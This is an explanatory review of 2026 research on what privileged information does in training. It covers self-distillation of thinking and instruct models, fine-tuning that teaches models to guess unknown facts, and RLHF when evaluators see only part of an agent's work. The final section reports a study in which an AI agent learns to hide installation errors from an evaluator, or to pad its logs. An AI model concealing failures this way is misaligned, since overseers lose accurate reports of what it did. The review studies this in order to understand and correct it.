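### Which information helps which models?

Several studies from the second half of 2026 compare instruct models, which answer fairly directly, with thinking models, which write out long chains of reasoning first. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models with full maths solutions in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The worst affected, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. Two instruct models trained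 on a number puzzle each gained about 0.6 points, which is too little to support a firm conclusion.

A control experiment suggests that the teacher's access to the solution is the cause. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose to 39.2% when a larger model that saw only the problem taught it, but fell to 35.0% when the larger model also saw the solution. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls the first arrangement information-symmetric and the second information-asymmetric.

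The damage appeared when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models matched or beat the originals, but they lost this advantage at 32,000 tokens or more. Kaur and colleagues also counted forks, points where the teacher gives no single token a probability above 25%. When the teacher saw the full solution, the typical share of forks fell from 8.3% to 3.5% in a thinking model's answers but hardly changed in those of an instruct model, which deliberates less to begin with. When Kaur and colleagues switched off a model's thinking during training but left it on for the test, its score stayed the same, and *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports the same pattern.

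#### Wrong answers and unrelated solutions

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, varied what the teacher saw while training five models, two of them instruct models. When training used only the first 256 tokens of each answer, showing the teacher full solutions raised the average score by 0.9 points. Showing it solutions to unrelated problems lowered the score by 0.7 points, and showing it only the correct final answers lowered it by 3.7. With 1,024 tokens, all three lowered the score, and final answers alone lowered it the most, by 5.0 points.

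Kaur and colleagues had found that final answers did less harm than full solutions. The two studies used different models, training lengths and versions of the divergence, so it is hard to tell why they disagree.

Li and colleagues also gave the teacher wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.0% before training, 39.9% after training with correct answers, and 42.2% and 40.8% after training with two kinds of wrong answer, so knowledge of the correct answer can't be what helped it. Part of the effect may come from any change to the teacher's prompt. The other model in this test, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse with both correct and wrong answers. The scores come from 120 competition problems and a single random seed for training, so differences of one or two points mean little.

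Self-distillation can still be attractive because it takes little compute. In another test by the same researchers, Qwen3-1.7B reached 38.0% after 0.66 hours of processor time with self-distillation, while ordinary reinforcement learning took 114 hours to reach 37.1%. For models with four and eight billion parameters, however, both methods ended close to or below the starting score.

#### Sixteen kinds of hint

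*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison on agent tasks, covering 16 kinds of privileged information. Most of this information came from a stronger model's successful attempt at the same task. The table shows the share of tasks that two four-billion-parameter models completed. The tasks were household chores in a text game, everyday jobs in simulated apps, and customer service for a shop.

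| What the teacher saw | Instruct: chores | Instruct: apps | Instruct: shop | Thinking: chores | Thinking: apps | Thinking: shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 10.4% | 7.8% | 36.7% | 47.0% | 4.7% | 62.6% |
| Actions | 71.7% | 27.2% | 44.2% | 78.8% | 9.8% | 61.9% |
| Actions and their results | 86.9% | 29.7% | 44.5% | 92.1% | 13.2% | 46.9% |
| Actions, results and reasoning | 87.9% | 29.9% | 49.1% | 91.0% | 11.9% | 51.5% |
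| Advice on strategy and likely mistakes | 70.4% | 15.6% | 44.2% | 87.8% | 6.8% | 66.1% |

Every kind of hint helped the instruct model, and detailed records usually helped it most. The thinking model also improved greatly at the chores. In the shop, it lost 16 points when the teacher saw actions and results, but gained 3.5 with general advice. It solved 89% of the shop tasks at least once in four tries, so Zou and colleagues suggest that it already had good strategies there and that detailed examples interfered with them. The scores come from each model's best stretch of training, so they are somewhat inflated.

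The effect therefore depends on the task as well as the type of model. A thinking model can learn a lot from a detailed record when it is weak at the task, but learning from one can hurt its performance more when it is already good.

Zou and colleagues also tested information that can't transfer from teacher to student. They changed the chores so that finishing one revealed a secret key, and only the key counted towards the score. With the key in its prompt, the model scored 98.1%. But training with a teacher that saw only the key didn't improve the student, because each task had its own key and the student would never see it in advance. A record of how to do the chore helped equally whether it ended with the true key or a false one.

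How much a hint helps the teacher is therefore a poor guide to how much the student will learn. Zou and colleagues found a better guide by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and student gave to the tokens in the student's failed attempts. Hints tended to work best when the teacher's probabilities fell further below the student's at the actual mistakes than at the same point in other attempts.

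#### Changing the hint or the teacher

Engineers can choose hints that reveal less about the answer. In one experiment in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a strong model taught a weaker one. The student scored 63.0 on an exam benchmark when the teacher had no hint and 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer. It scored 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints without the calculations, a kind of plan the student can learn to produce for itself.

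Another option is to keep giving the teacher the solution but alter the teacher. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering the Teacher* that students sometimes justify a step by citing a reference solution they have never seen. The researchers adjusted the teacher's internal activity to discourage such references and encourage reconsidering steps. Students of the adjusted teacher reconsidered their steps and cited unseen solutions about as often as the original model did. They were also more accurate than students of an unadjusted teacher.

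All these experiments used fairly small open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. The results matter beyond these models because developers already use related methods for commercial coding agents, such as Composer 2.5.

### Facts the writer knew and the model doesn't

People who write example answers for a language model also have privileged information, namely what they know or can look up. Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning on such examples. Suppose annotators state the birthplaces of minor composers, and for each composer the model can narrow the possibilities to ten equally likely towns. The model fits the examples best by naming one of the ten at random, in the annotators' confident tone. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, this policy averages −0.8. Answering "I don't know" would score higher, but annotators who know the answer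 never demonstrate that response.

This argument matters more because fine-tuning often fails to teach the missing facts. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to the fine-tuning data, but 0% recall of newly introduced entities with uncommon names. In earlier experiments by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), described in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models learned examples containing new facts more slowly than examples that matched facts they had already learned. Once the models had learned the examples with new facts, they could make more mistakes about the earlier ones.

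Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a direct remedy in *Stick to What You Know*. They removed from the example answers whatever the model didn't know. For each factual claim in 3,468 answers, they generated five questions and had the untrained model answer each one twice. They counted the claim as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. About a fifth of the claims failed this test for Qwen3-4B. Another model then rewrote the answers without those claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

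The table shows how the fine-tuned models did when asked for biographies of 500 people.

| Example answers used for training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people wrote them | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Written by the untrained model | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Without claims to which the model gave a low probability | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Without claims that failed the question test | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

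The question test halved the number of supported claims, but it cut unsupported ones from about 9,000 to 2,000. Each biography the model wrote still had about ten supported claims, while the unsupported ones fell from 18 to 8. Some of that improvement comes from declining to write about obscure people. Becker and colleagues say the model became more cautious, not better informed, though caution may still be the better policy for someone relying on the answers.

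They also reproduced the effect by varying only the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data, which supports the argument that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Training the model on its own answers brought no improvement, probably because those answers already contained guesses and so did not stay within what the model knew.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that new facts interfere with similar facts the model has already stored. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even alongside many other new facts. If learning unknown facts taught a general habit of guessing, names like "Loc_fcfb42" should have caused errors too.

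The two explanations cover different mistakes, so both may be right. Interference explains how a model loses facts it had learned, while guessing explains why it makes claims about people about whom it had learned little. Self-distillation reduced the interference in that study, so it can help preserve old knowledge even though it harmed reasoning in the maths experiments.

### When people rate work they only partly see

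In the reverse case, the person sees less than the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and the model is trained to maximize a reward inferred from their choices. But an AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show the evaluator only a short log.

These people rate behaviour rather than demonstrate it, so the AI doesn't copy their habits. It is rewarded for anything that looks good to them, including behaviour no person would have demonstrated.

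*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that installs software and can hide error messages. If the log is empty, the evaluator doesn't know whether the AI skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 5, a failure with a visible error −3, a hidden failure −4 and skipping 0 (these numbers are invented). If the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, they value an empty log at −1.

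| | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

RLHF therefore trains the AI to hide errors. This would change only if the evaluator believed that more than 75% of empty logs came from hidden failures.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the evaluator suspects the AI skipped the installation. The AI then learns to print a long log to prove it did the work, although the evaluator would rather not read one.

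#### The theorem

Lang and colleagues prove that these two kinds of failure cover every case, under certain assumptions. Let J(π) be the true average value of a policy and J_obs(π) its average value to the evaluator. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work, counting zero whenever they don't, and let E⁻(π) be the same for underestimates. Then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

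Suppose RLHF finds a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, and the truly best policy looks worse. The RLHF policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger, so the evaluator overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and the needlessly long log is an example of overjustification.

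The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the evaluator's choices follow the Boltzmann model given their beliefs, and that feedback is unlimited. It doesn't quantify the loss. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator's beliefs and doesn't require intent. Lang et al. cite two other 2024 studies, by Denison et al. and Wen et al., as detailed evidence that such behaviour emerges in practice when evaluators see only part of the work or have little time.

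#### Allowing for what the evaluator missed

An algorithm could take the evaluator's limited view into account, much as inverse reinforcement learning can allow for a demonstrator's false beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings based on the two installation examples. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. An algorithm that was given exactly what the evaluator would believe after each log found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

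In the remaining setting, the AI still learned to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI was hiding errors, so ratings of this kind can't show that the evaluator would object to the hiding, however many are collected. A real evaluator's beliefs would also be much harder to specify than a simulated one's.

Some evaluations could instead use a complete record of what the AI did, which costs more but removes the ambiguity. Evaluators could also ask the AI about what they didn't see, but this helps only if they can tell whether its answers are true.
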